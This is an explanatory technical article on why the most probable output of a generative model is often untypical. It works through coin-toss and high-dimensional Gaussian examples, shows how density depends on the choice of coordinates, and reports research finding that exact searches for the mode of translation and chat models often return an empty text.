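# Why the highest-likelihood output is often unrepresentative, and what that means for safe generation

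## What do likelihood, mode and typical set mean?

A generative model represents the probability distribution of some kind of data, such as sentences or photographs, and a computer can draw new examples from that distribution. Many such models can also compute how probable an existing example is. The most probable examples are often not the best ones. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched an English–German translation model exhaustively and found that for more than half of the test sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string, which contains no words. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew translations at random from similar models and found that they were of reasonable quality and rarely empty. These findings are compatible because a model's single most probable output can differ from the kind of output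 it usually produces. A few terms from probability and information theory help distinguish the two.

### Probability, density and bits

The likelihood of an object is the probability a model assigns to it. A language model builds a text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the reply has probability 0.18. Each further token lowers the product, which soon becomes too small to handle, so researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities instead and call the sum the log-likelihood.

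For continuous data, such as a length or a sound pressure, any exact value has probability zero, so likelihood means density, or probability per unit of volume. A density can exceed 1. For example, a number spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 has density 2 throughout that range. Multiplying this density by the width of an interval in the range gives the probability that the number falls there, so the chance that it falls between 0.1 and 0.2 is 2 × 0.1, or 0.2.

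Density also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the logarithm of some quantity follows the standard bell curve. The density of the logarithm peaks at 0, which corresponds to a quantity of 1, but the density of the quantity itself peaks at about 0.37. The peak moves even though the probability of any given range is the same on both scales.

Pixel values in digital photographs are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many models treat them as continuous. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) point out in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that a continuous model could then reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating its density on the whole numbers. The usual remedy is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. The average log density then never exceeds the average log-probability that a matching model of the original whole-number pictures would assign.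 The negative of that average log-probability, in base 2, is the average number of bits needed to store a picture without loss.

Papers on image models usually report likelihood in bits per dimension. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, defines this as the negative log-likelihood divided by the product of log 2 and the number of values in the picture. Lower scores are better. Kolesnikov, Pinto and Tschannen (2024), in *Jet*, explain that a score of 3.1 means an average uncertainty of 3.1 bits per value, and that a model of uniformly random pictures would score about 8. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, their model scored 3.02 and an older one, Flow++, scored 3.08. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all, so the difference comes to about 190 bits per picture. This means that the newer model makes a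 test photograph about 2¹⁹⁰ times more probable, taking the geometric average.

### Mode, mass, entropy and typical set

A biased coin is enough to show the remaining terms. Let it land heads three times in four, and toss it four times.

The mode is the single object with the highest probability or density. Here it is four heads in a row, with probability 0.32. Any particular sequence with exactly one tail has a probability of only 0.11, but there are four such sequences, and together they have a probability mass of 0.42. The most likely number of tails is therefore one, even though the most likely sequence has none.

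Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of minus log probability over draws from the distribution. A coin that lands heads 75% of the time has an entropy of 0.81 bits per toss, or 3.25 bits for four tosses, compared with 4 bits for four tosses of a fair coin. For the biased coin, minus log probability is 1.66 bits for four heads, well below the entropy, and 3.25 bits for any sequence with exactly one tail, equal to the entropy.

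The typical set consists of the objects whose negative log probability is close to the entropy. In the four-toss example, a tight tolerance gives a typical set that contains the four sequences with one tail and excludes the mode. This set accounts for less than half of the draws because there are only four tosses. MacKay (2003), in *The Source Coding Theorem*, uses a longer example, strings of 100 binary digits in which each digit is 1 with probability 0.1. The entropy is 46.9 bits. The fifteen random strings MacKay prints have negative log probabilities between 37.3 and 65.9 bits, while the mode, a string of 100 zeros, has a negative log probability of 15.2 bits.

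"Close to the entropy" is a loose phrase. Closeness is measured on a logarithmic scale, so, as MacKay cautions, members of a typical set do not have roughly equal probabilities. The likeliest of the fifteen strings is several hundred million times more probable than the least likely. The phrase also leaves the tolerance unspecified, and the tolerance affects whether the typical set includes the mode. The statistics blog post *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* gives the example of a ten-dimensional bell curve whose entropy is 14.18 and whose minus log density at the mode is 9.19, both in natural logarithms. A tolerance of 1 takes in 34% of random draws, while a tolerance of 5 takes in 97% but also includes the mode. In a hundred dimensions, a set that covers 99% of draws excludes the mode. The claim that the mode is untypical therefore applies to high-dimensional data,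 which includes nearly all texts and pictures.

### How generative models produce samples

Sampling means drawing an output at random in proportion to its probability. The main families of model sample in different ways, and only some can also compute how probable a given output is.

| Family | How it produces a sample | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model, including most language models | It draws the first token from its predicted probabilities, then each later token given the ones already drawn | Exact |
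| Normalizing flow | It draws noise from a simple distribution and passes it through an invertible function | Exact |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | It draws a random code, which a decoder network turns into an object | A lower bound |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | A generator network turns noise into an object, having learned to fool a second network that separates real from generated examples | None |
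| Diffusion model | It starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps | A bound, or a costly numerical estimate |

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the first two families as different ways to compute an exact likelihood. An autoregressive model multiplies probabilities, as above. A normalizing flow runs its function backwards, from the object to the noise, then computes the density of that noise and corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes space at that point.

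To compute an object's exact likelihood, a VAE would have to add up the contributions of every code that could have produced it. This is not feasible, so VAEs use a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. Sources disagree on how to classify these models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) counts them as explicit models, which define a probability at least up to a bound. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, groups them with GANs as implicit models because neither has a computable likelihood.

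Diffusion models matter most in practice because they and the closely related flow-matching models are the most successful generators of images and video. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how much computation their likelihoods require. The early versions add up bounds over all the noise-removal steps. The continuous-time versions have a well-defined likelihood, but computing it means following the whole path between picture and noise, which typically takes 100 to 1,000 runs of the network for one picture. The paper's method needs about a hundredth as many runs.

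### Fitting by likelihood and choosing by likelihood

Likelihood has separate roles in training and decoding. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a model's parameters to make the average log-likelihood of the training examples as high as possible. Decoding is the rule a system uses to choose a text from a language model's probabilities. A developer can use likelihood for training without using it for decoding.

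The most likely output of a correctly fitted model can be unlike the data. If someone tosses a coin 100 times, sees 75 heads, and fits a model by maximum likelihood, the model gives heads a probability of 0.75. If they then generate new sequences by always choosing the most likely one, every sequence is all heads, even though a quarter of the recorded tosses were tails.

The average negative log-likelihood of real data under a model equals the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is non-negative and is zero only when the model and the data have the same distribution. Training cannot change the entropy. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains that maximising likelihood therefore amounts to minimising the divergence, which becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the data contain. So the training objective rewards a model for covering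 the whole range of the data rather than for having a good mode.

High likelihood does not guarantee good samples. Theis and colleagues combine an excellent image model with white noise, so that 99 samples in 100 are pure noise. The mixture's log-likelihood is lower than the original model's by at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, this is roughly 0.002 bits per dimension, far less than the gap between the two models compared earlier. Conversely, a lookup table of stored training pictures produces convincing samples but has a very poor likelihood on new pictures.

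Even a model that fits its training data perfectly can have a bad text as its mode. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and training data in which one of ten bad texts occasionally replaces the good one. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad text becomes the mode once the replacement rate passes about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. At a rate of one in a trillion, a perfectly trained model gives its highest probability to a bad text, yet sampling from it produces a bad text only about once in a trillion draws. For a simple sentence with only 20 good translations, a bad text would become the mode only if bad texts replaced more than a third of the data.

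Errors of another kind hurt sampling and spare the mode. In a second example from Yoshida and colleagues, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake. Samples contain ten mistakes on average, while the mode contains none, because the correct spelling of each word is likelier than any misspelling. An error-free sample would turn up about three times in 100,000. (The paper prints 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is wrong.)

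Eikema and Aziz treat the search for the mode as a decision rule that needs its own justification. It is the best rule if an output gets full credit for matching the correct translation exactly and none otherwise, but people don't judge translations that way. They do not conclude that a system should return one random sample instead. Single samples scored 25.9 on an automatic measure of translation quality, averaged over six language directions, while beam search scored 29.4. Beam search is the standard way to approximate the mode, and it keeps only a few of the best partial translations at each step. A modest push towards likelihood can also help with images. When Ai and colleagues used their fast likelihood estimates to adjust generated pictures slightly, a two-step generator beat a 1,024-step one on a standard measure of image quality.

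### Three ways to select an output

Often a user wants an output of a certain kind, such as a picture of a dog. Write x for an object and c for a category. Three probabilities then come into play. The distribution of objects in general is p(x). The class-conditional distribution p(x|c) is the distribution of objects within the category, so it concerns how common this picture is among pictures of dogs. The category probability p(c|x) is the probability that a given object belongs to the category, and it is what a classifier reports. Bayes' rule links them:

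p(c|x) = p(x|c) × p(c) / p(x)

where p(c) is the share of all objects that belong to the category.

Suppose one picture in ten shows a dog, and a particular picture makes up a millionth of all dog pictures and a ten-millionth of all non-dog pictures. Bayes' rule gives it a 53% probability of being a dog picture. A second picture makes up a billionth of dog pictures, so it is a thousand times rarer among them than the first, but it never occurs among non-dog pictures, so its probability of being a dog picture is 100%.

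The category probability also differs in kind from the other two. The values of p(x|c) add up to 1 over all objects, so a high value for some objects leaves less for the rest. The values of p(c|x) don't have to add up to 1 as x varies, so any number of pictures can have a value of 0.99.

A system that has to produce a member of category c can follow one of these rules:

- Sample from p(x|c), which means drawing an object at random, as often as it occurs within the category.
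- Take the mode of p(x|c), which means returning the single likeliest member of the category.
- Maximise p(c|x), which means returning the object that the classifier most confidently places in the category.

Translation fits the same scheme if c is the source sentence. Sampling from p(x|c) gives the reasonable translations that Eikema and Aziz drew, while taking its mode often gives the empty string. Maximising p(c|x) differs from both. Since p(c) is the same for every object, Bayes' rule makes it equivalent to maximising p(x|c)/p(x), which is how much more common an object is within the category than in general. This ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny, so the object that maximises p(c|x) can be one that almost never occurs, even within the category.

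## Why is the most probable outcome untypical in high dimensions?

The most probable outcome can still almost never happen, because there are so many others that their combined probability is far higher. For coin tosses, we can count the outcomes exactly.

### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, and it has a 90% chance of landing heads each time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but its probability is only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

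If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, one particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails has a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The all-heads sequence is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as probable. But there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ sequences with exactly ten tails, and together they have a probability of about 13%.

| Tails | Probability of one such sequence | Number of sequences | Total probability |
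|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 13.2% |
| 15 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3% |
| 20 | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% |

Each extra tail divides the probability of a sequence by 9 but multiplies the number of sequences, by 100 for the first tail, 49.5 for the second, and less each time after that. The multiplier is 9.1 for the tenth tail and 8.2, which is below 9, for the eleventh, so ten is the most probable number of tails. About 94% of runs have between 5 and 15 tails. About 3 × 10¹⁷ sequences do, which is less than a trillionth of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

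A case study from the statistical software project Stan considers 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The all-heads sequence is about 10¹² times more probable than any particular sequence with 80 heads. Yet in a million simulated runs, the number of heads ranged from 59 to 96, so no run was all heads.

The smallest set of sequences that covers a given share of runs always includes the mode, because building it means adding the likeliest sequences first. For the 90% coin, adding every sequence with fewer than five tails raises the coverage from 94% to 96% and lengthens a list of 3 × 10¹⁷ sequences by only about four million. Runs hardly ever produce the mode, whether or not the set includes it.

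### The asymptotic equipartition property

The general result behind the coin example is the asymptotic equipartition property. Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent draws from a distribution p with entropy H. Then, as n grows,

−(1/n) log p(x₁, …, xₙ) → H

The arrow means that, for any tolerance, the probability that the left side misses H by more than the tolerance goes to zero.

Because the draws are independent, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the p(xᵢ), so its negative logarithm is the sum of the terms −log p(xᵢ). These terms are independent copies of a random number whose expected value is H, by the definition of entropy. Dividing the sum by the sequence length n gives their average, which approaches H as n grows, by the law of large numbers.

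MacKay's *The Source Coding Theorem* also bounds how fast this happens. If σ² is the variance of a single term, the probability that the average over n terms differs from H by more than β is at most σ²/(nβ²). For the 90% coin, a head contributes 0.15 bits and a tail 3.32 bits, which gives an average of 0.47 bits per toss and a standard deviation of 0.95 bits. Over n tosses, the standard deviation of the total is 0.95 × √n bits, while the mode's information content is 0.317 × n bits below the entropy. After 100 tosses, that gap is 31.7 bits, or 3.3 standard deviations, so the mode is unusual. After 10,000 tosses, the gap is 3,170 bits, or 33 standard deviations, and the mode is practically unobservable.

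The property also limits the size of the typical set. With a tolerance of ε per draw, each member has a probability of at least 2^(−n(H+ε)). Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so there are at most 2^(n(H+ε)) members. A compression program can therefore number the members and store nearly any sequence drawn from the distribution in about nH bits.

Words in a text and pixels in a picture are not independent. The property extends to many processes with dependence, provided that their statistics stay the same along the sequence and their long-run averages settle down, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the person with the 90% coin writes down 100 heads without tossing on half of all occasions. The entropy is then about 24.5 bits, but half the records have a negative log probability of 1 bit and nearly all the rest are scattered around 48 bits. Fewer than one record in a hundred has a value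 near the entropy. The mode, 100 heads, now makes up half of all records.

### Gaussian distributions

In continuous spaces, density replaces the probability of one sequence, and volume replaces the number of sequences. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume lies far from the centre. In Stan's case study, for example, the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills 52% of it in three dimensions and about 0.2% in ten.

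A sample from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is d independent draws from the standard bell curve. The log density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2, so the density peaks at the centre. But r² is the sum of the d squared draws, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). This puts r close to √d. A small change in r² changes r by about that amount divided by 2√d, so the standard deviation of r is about √(2d)/(2√d), or 0.71, however large d is.

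A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions the typical radius is 55.4, with a spread of about 0.7. Nearly all draws therefore lie in a thin shell between radius 53 and radius 58. The log density of a draw at radius r is r²/2 lower than at the centre. This difference averages d/2, or 1,536 nats, which is 0.72 bits per dimension, twelve times the gap between the two CIFAR-10 models compared earlier. The log density varies by only about 39 nats between draws.

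The shell contains the draws because its volume more than makes up for its low density. Its density is lower than that of an equally thin shell at half the radius by a factor of about 10⁵⁰⁰, but its volume is larger by a factor of about 10⁹²⁴.

Simulations show the same pattern in fewer dimensions. In Stan's case study, 99% of 10,000 points drawn from a 256-dimensional Gaussian had log densities between −395 and −336, compared with −235 at the centre. In the forum discussion of *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, one participant drew five million points in 30 dimensions, and the highest log density among them was about −30, below the −28 at the centre.

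### In which respects the mode is untypical

By some measures, the centre of a Gaussian is a good representative of its draws. In 3,072 dimensions, the centre is about 55.4 from a typical draw, while two independent draws are about √(2d), or 78.4, apart, because their difference has a variance of 2 in every coordinate. The centre is therefore the best single guess for getting as close as possible to an unseen draw. A small ball around the centre is also more likely to contain a draw than a ball of the same size anywhere else.

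Whether the centre looks typical depends on the statistic. The average of its 3,072 coordinates is 0, and the same average for a draw is usually within a few hundredths of 0, so the centre looks ordinary. The average squared coordinate clearly separates the two, because it is 0 at the centre and between 0.95 and 1.05 for about 95% of draws.

According to Stan's case study, the average member of a population is, paradoxically, an outlier, because being close to average in many features at once is unusual. Physicists sometimes use one average data set to represent all the data sets an experiment might produce. They call it an Asimov data set, after an Isaac Asimov story in which a single voter represents the whole electorate. The case study warns that this technique is easy to misuse.

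Conversely, a typical log density doesn't guarantee that an object resembles a draw. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a run of 90 heads followed by 10 tails has a negative log probability equal to the entropy of 100 flips, yet anyone who saw it would suspect the coin had been swapped. A reader of *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* gave a similar example for a ten-dimensional standard normal. The points (√10, 0, …, 0) and (1, 1, …, 1) have the same log density, which equals the average over draws. Log density is a single number that leaves out nearly everything else about an object. This limits how much typicality can explain when an image model misjudges an unfamiliar picture.

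The forum discussion includes a dispute about whether the mode is a good choice even for a gambler. The statistician Michael Betancourt had written that backing the favourite in every game of a basketball tournament is a terrible strategy, because a tournament with no upsets is rare. Another participant replied with an example of four matches in which each favourite has a three in four chance of winning, and a one-dollar ticket pays ten dollars if all four results are right. A ticket on the four favourites returns $3.16 on average. Buying all four tickets with exactly one upset wins more often, 42% of the time against 32%, but costs four dollars and returns only $4.22 on average.

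The reply is right that the mode is the best buy when every ticket costs and pays the same. But it relies on a payoff that rewards only an exact match, a kind of payoff that Eikema and Aziz considered wrong for translation. If the bet were on the number of upsets, predicting none would be a poor choice in a tournament of 63 games.

### Density depends on the coordinates

The mode of a continuous distribution also moves when the coordinates change, as the earlier example of a quantity and its logarithm showed. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, base a general argument on this. They start from the formula for changing variables. If z = f(x) is an invertible recoding of x, then in one dimension

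p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′ is the slope of f. Density falls where the recoding stretches the axis and rises where it squeezes it.

The outcome with the highest probability density depends on the variable used to describe the outcomes. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides between 0 and 1 metre, and the side length x has probability density 2x. This density is highest for the largest tiles. If we describe the same tiles by their area, x², we divide the density by the slope of x², which is 2x, and get a density of 1 everywhere. If we use the square of the area, x⁴, the density is 2x/(4x³), or 1/(2x²), which is highest for the smallest tiles. The probabilities of ranges don't change, so three-quarters of the tiles have sides longer than half a metre in all three descriptions.

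Converting side to area is one case of a general method. Replacing each value with the share of draws that fall below it always produces a uniform distribution. Le Lan and Dinh show that recoding can also impose any ranking. Their method starts with a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, and stretches the axis at each point by a factor of p(x)/s(x). The new density is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). In many dimensions, stretching a single coordinate is enough.

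Their second theorem is more surprising: in two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is a recoding that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The proof first transforms the distribution into a uniform one. It then rotates a small region around the midpoint of the two points, turning the inner part by 180 degrees and keeping the outer edge fixed, and finally reverses the first transformation. A recoding can therefore move a different object to the centre of a standard Gaussian without changing the distribution.

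The typical set, like the mode, depends on the choice of coordinates. In uniform coordinates every point has the same density, so every point counts as typical. A less extreme example, from the post on the typical set, replaces each coordinate of a ten-dimensional Gaussian with its exponential. The new mode is the point that used to be (−1, −1, …, −1), which was typical before the change because it lay √10 from the old centre. Betancourt agrees that continuous spaces have no single typical set that stays the same under every change of coordinates. He adds that most of the sets obtained in different coordinates share the same broad features, in particular their distance from the mode.

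Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that, in practice, people rarely choose coordinates in order to mislead a density model. They are concerned that the default coordinates, which come from cameras, film standards and image processing, were not designed to make density match what people find normal. They illustrate this with a made-up distribution in which nearly all pixels are spread over shades close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.) The white pixels would stand out in a picture, but they have the same density as the blackish ones, because the blackish ones are spread over a thousand times more volume. Even a perfect density model would therefore flag only the grey pixels.

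The argument does not apply directly to text, because each text has a probability, not a density, and a one-to-one recoding leaves that probability unchanged. A hundred heads is the most probable sequence whether it is written in letters, digits or Morse code. Betancourt traces the difference to how size is measured in discrete and continuous spaces. Discrete objects can be counted, and one-to-one relabelling does not change the count, but volume in a continuous space depends on the choice of coordinates. A stored photograph is also a discrete object, so the argument concerns the density that a continuous model assigns to it, not the probability of the file.

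Le Lan and Dinh see a similar freedom in discrete data, where we can choose what counts as one object. Splitting text into tokens differently, reducing words to their dictionary forms, or switching to another language can merge or separate items and so change their probabilities.

For continuous data, changing coordinates can change the mode of p(x|c), but it does not affect the other two selection rules from the previous section. Sampling is unaffected because each region keeps its probability. Maximising p(c|x) is unaffected because it is equivalent to maximising p(x|c)/p(x), in which the stretching factor cancels.

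### When the mode is representative

Whether the mode is untypical depends mostly on the total entropy, not on high dimension alone. Entropy is the average of minus log probability, which is lowest at the mode, so the mode's probability is at least 2^(−H), where H is the entropy in bits. If the entropy is 1 bit, the mode has a probability of at least one half. A coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time has an entropy of only 1.14 bits over 100 tosses, and 90% of runs are all heads. A one-word answer to an easy factual question can also have a mode this probable. But the mode becomes rare as the sequence gets longer. Over 10,000 tosses of the same coin, the entropy is 114 bits, and fewer than one run in 20,000 is all heads.

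The gap also disappears at the other extreme, a fair coin, because every sequence of tosses has the same probability and is therefore both a mode and a member of the typical set. For a coin that lands heads with probability q, where q is at least a half, the mode's negative log-probability is below the entropy by (1 − q) × log₂(q/(1 − q)) bits per toss. This gap peaks at 0.40 bits when q is about 0.78 and falls to 0.01 bits when q is 0.999. The 80% coin in Stan's case study therefore has close to the largest possible gap.

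The mode can also become representative when outcomes are grouped and the mode is the most probable group. If someone records only the number of heads in 100 tosses of the 90% coin, the most probable count is 90. Its negative log probability is 2.9 bits, close to the count's entropy of about 3.6 bits, so it is typical. This count groups all sequences with 90 heads, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Similarly, the density of the Gaussian's radius peaks at about 55.4, which is where the draws are. People tend to group outcomes this way without noticing, since few who picture "a run of 100 tosses" have a particular order in mind. That is probably why it seems odd that all heads is the most probable sequence.

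The grouping has to be coarse enough for the most probable result to be typical. Suppose the person instead records the number of heads in each of the 50 successive pairs of tosses. Two heads is the most probable result for every pair, so the most probable record is fifty twos, which is again the all-heads sequence.

Texts can naturally be grouped by meaning. In Yoshida and colleagues' example of the scientific paper, a bad text can be more probable than any single good abstract, but the good abstracts together are more probable than the bad texts as long as bad texts make up less than half of the data. Majority voting uses the same kind of grouping. A system samples many solutions to a problem, groups them by final answer, and returns the most common answer.

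Someone has to choose the groups, and the choice affects which group is most probable. Le Lan and Dinh regard this as an advantage over density, because choosing groups makes explicit which differences matter. The right choice depends on the use. For example, a tourist may treat two translations of a sentence as the same when a court would not.

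## What does a language model's most probable text look like?

Researchers have computed the single most probable output of several translation and chat models, and for a large share of inputs it is empty. Users rarely see this because ordinary decoding often misses the most probable text and returns a reasonable one instead.

### Greedy, beam and exact search

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step until it reaches the end-of-text token. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that this can miss a probable word that comes only after an improbable one. Suppose a text can start with "The", which has a probability of 0.6, or "A", which has 0.4. The most probable continuation of "The" has a probability of 0.3, and that of "A" has 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a text with a probability of 0.18, while the most probable text starts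 with "A" and has a probability of 0.36.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts. A beam of ten extends each of its ten partial texts by every token in the vocabulary, keeps the ten most probable results, and stops when the best of them is complete. A beam of two would find the more probable text in the example. But any beam can drop the start of the most probable text if enough other partial texts are more probable at that step.

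Stahlberg and Byrne note that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more texts of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe, so checking every text is impossible. Their exact search skips nearly all of them because adding a token always lowers a text's probability. Once it finds a complete text with a probability of 1 in 5,000, it can discard every partial text that is less probable than that. Partial texts of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and no more than 5,000 of them can remain at any given length. The search starts from the beam-search result and tries the end token first at each point, which gives it a high probability threshold early on.

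This works well on the models below, but may not on every model. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) analyzes the search in terms of complexity theory and notes that finding the most probable complete text can be hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute.

Beam search can return a bad text either because it missed a better text that was more probable, which is a search error, or because the model gives the bad text a higher probability. A good result is ambiguous too, since the search may have missed a bad text that was more probable. Exact search always returns the most probable text, called the mode, so any fault in its output comes from the model's distribution.

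### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne tested an English–German model on 2,169 news sentences. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Searching with a beam of 100 took ten times as long as with a beam of 10 and still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. Empty modes also occurred in other models, making up 47.7% of modes for a recurrent network, 41.2% for a convolutional one and 25.8% for a larger and better version of the main model. For source sentences longer than 40 tokens, nearly every mode was empty.

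Stahlberg and Byrne then required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source. Many of the most probable translations that met this requirement were still less than half as long as the source, and they concluded that the model has an inherent bias towards short texts. But when they fixed the length to that of the beam-search translation, the most probable translation of that length scored 37.0, the same as beam search on those sentences. When they used the length of the human translation instead, the score was 37.9.

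Widening the beam brings its output closer to the mode and eventually makes translations worse. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that beams of three to five usually beat greedy decoding but that quality falls beyond some larger size. In multilingual systems, a wide beam can also produce text in the wrong language. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that this error became more common as the beam grew. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) found a similar effect in the chat model Command R when the prompt and the requested answer were in different languages. For non-Indo-European languages, the share of answers in the right language fell from 73.9% with greedy decoding to 65.6% with a beam of ten.

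Beam search with a narrow beam is still a good choice for translation. In *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025), which studies translation with large language models, a beam of five consistently gave better translations than sampling but was slower.

### Repetition

Beam search fails differently in open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues used it to generate text with OpenAI's GPT-2 in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) and got repetitive passages. They also compared this text with human writing. According to the summary in Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), tokens in the human text had a much lower average probability, and their probability varied much more from one token to the next. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that maximising probability is the wrong aim for open-ended text, because people don't try to write the most probable sentence.

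Beam search is not exact, so their experiment does not show that the mode is repetitive. Yoshida gives a reason to think it often isn't. After a model has produced "cat" 20 times, a 21st "cat" is extremely probable, so a repeating text scores very well when beam search compares partial texts. But a complete text also needs an end token, which becomes less probable the longer the repetition goes on. Beam search can therefore get stuck on a repeating text that has a low probability once it is complete.

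Dividing a text's log-probability by its length is a common remedy for short outputs, but it makes repetition more likely. A long run of one word scores very well because almost every token in it is nearly certain. Repetition also has causes other than decoding. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on a model that reads text from images, reviews research on these causes and finds no single root cause. Some studies point to repetition in the training data, and others to mechanisms inside the network.

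### Are the samples any better?

Eikema and Aziz tested whether the whole distribution was flawed or only its mode. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and set aside 6,000 sentence pairs for each language. For these sentences, they compared the human translations, random samples and beam-search outputs by length, individual words, adjacent word pairs, and ordered word pairs that may have other words between them.

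In most cases the samples closely resembled the human translations. The beam-search outputs were usually too short, and their wording matched the training data least well.

The distributions were also very spread out. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each sentence, which covered 16% to 58% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On Sinhala and Nepali test sentences from other kinds of text, the samples covered less than 1%. For more than half of those sentences, all 1,000 samples were different, and the beam-search output was among the samples for fewer than one in ten.

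For 7% to 29% of the held-out sentences, at least one of the 1,000 sampled translations was empty. Those sentences had 1.2 empty samples on average, so across all held-out sentences, the average probability of sampling an empty translation was roughly 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 3,000.

Since no single translation stands out by frequency, Eikema and Aziz chose the one most similar to the rest, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. They drew 30 samples, scored each one against all 30 by treating them in turn as the correct translation, and returned the sample with the highest average score. An empty text does badly because it resembles none of the others. This method scored 30.2, compared with 29.4 for beam search and 25.9 for single samples on the same measure. Its advantage over beam search came from the languages with little training data, and beam search was still better for German.

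### The exact modes of larger models

Yoshida and colleagues ran exact searches on five models. MarianMT translates Chinese into English. They trained a version of GPT-2 further to add a fifth sentence to a four-sentence story. LLaMA-7B is a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it that other developers trained to follow instructions. The last column gives the geometric mean, over all inputs, of the probability of an empty output.

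| Model | Inputs | Empty modes | Probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | 2,002 sentences | 57.7% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2 for stories | 1,571 stories | 28.7% | 4 or 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 prompts | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 1,000 prompts | 16.0% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 1,000 prompts | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

The non-empty modes were often good, but the LLaMA family had other bad modes. Alpaca's mode was a tag meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 prompts. Guanaco's mode was sometimes a phrase from the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. When Yoshida blocked the empty output in LLaMA, 17.2% of its modes were a typesetting command that closes a block of code.

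Open-ended requests were the most likely to have an empty mode. For a request to recite the Declaration of Independence, Alpaca's mode is the first 151 tokens of the preamble. For a request to write a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, the mode is empty.

#### Modes of a given length

Yoshida and colleagues next looked for the most probable text of each length, using the translation and story models. This search is much slower. The best 12-token text has a low probability, so the search can discard fewer partial texts, and the authors stopped at 12 tokens. These are MarianMT's modes for a headline about a bombing in Thailand:

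| Length in tokens | Most probable translation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | 1 in 2,700 |
| 4 | Four people died | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 | Four people were killed. | 1 in 17,500 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 1 in 41,000 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 1 in 15,000 |

The empty translation is only about five times as probable as the 12-token one, which covers nearly everything in the headline.

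The paper also lists modes for randomly chosen inputs. Ten of these inputs were sentences whose mode was empty, though their human translations were 25 to 35 tokens long. For eight of the ten, the 12-token mode was grammatical but had to leave out some of the content. All 30 of the listed story endings were grammatical and fitted the story. In another example, about a girl with a telescope, the 7-token mode was "Sarah loved her new telescope.", which matches the human ending word for word.

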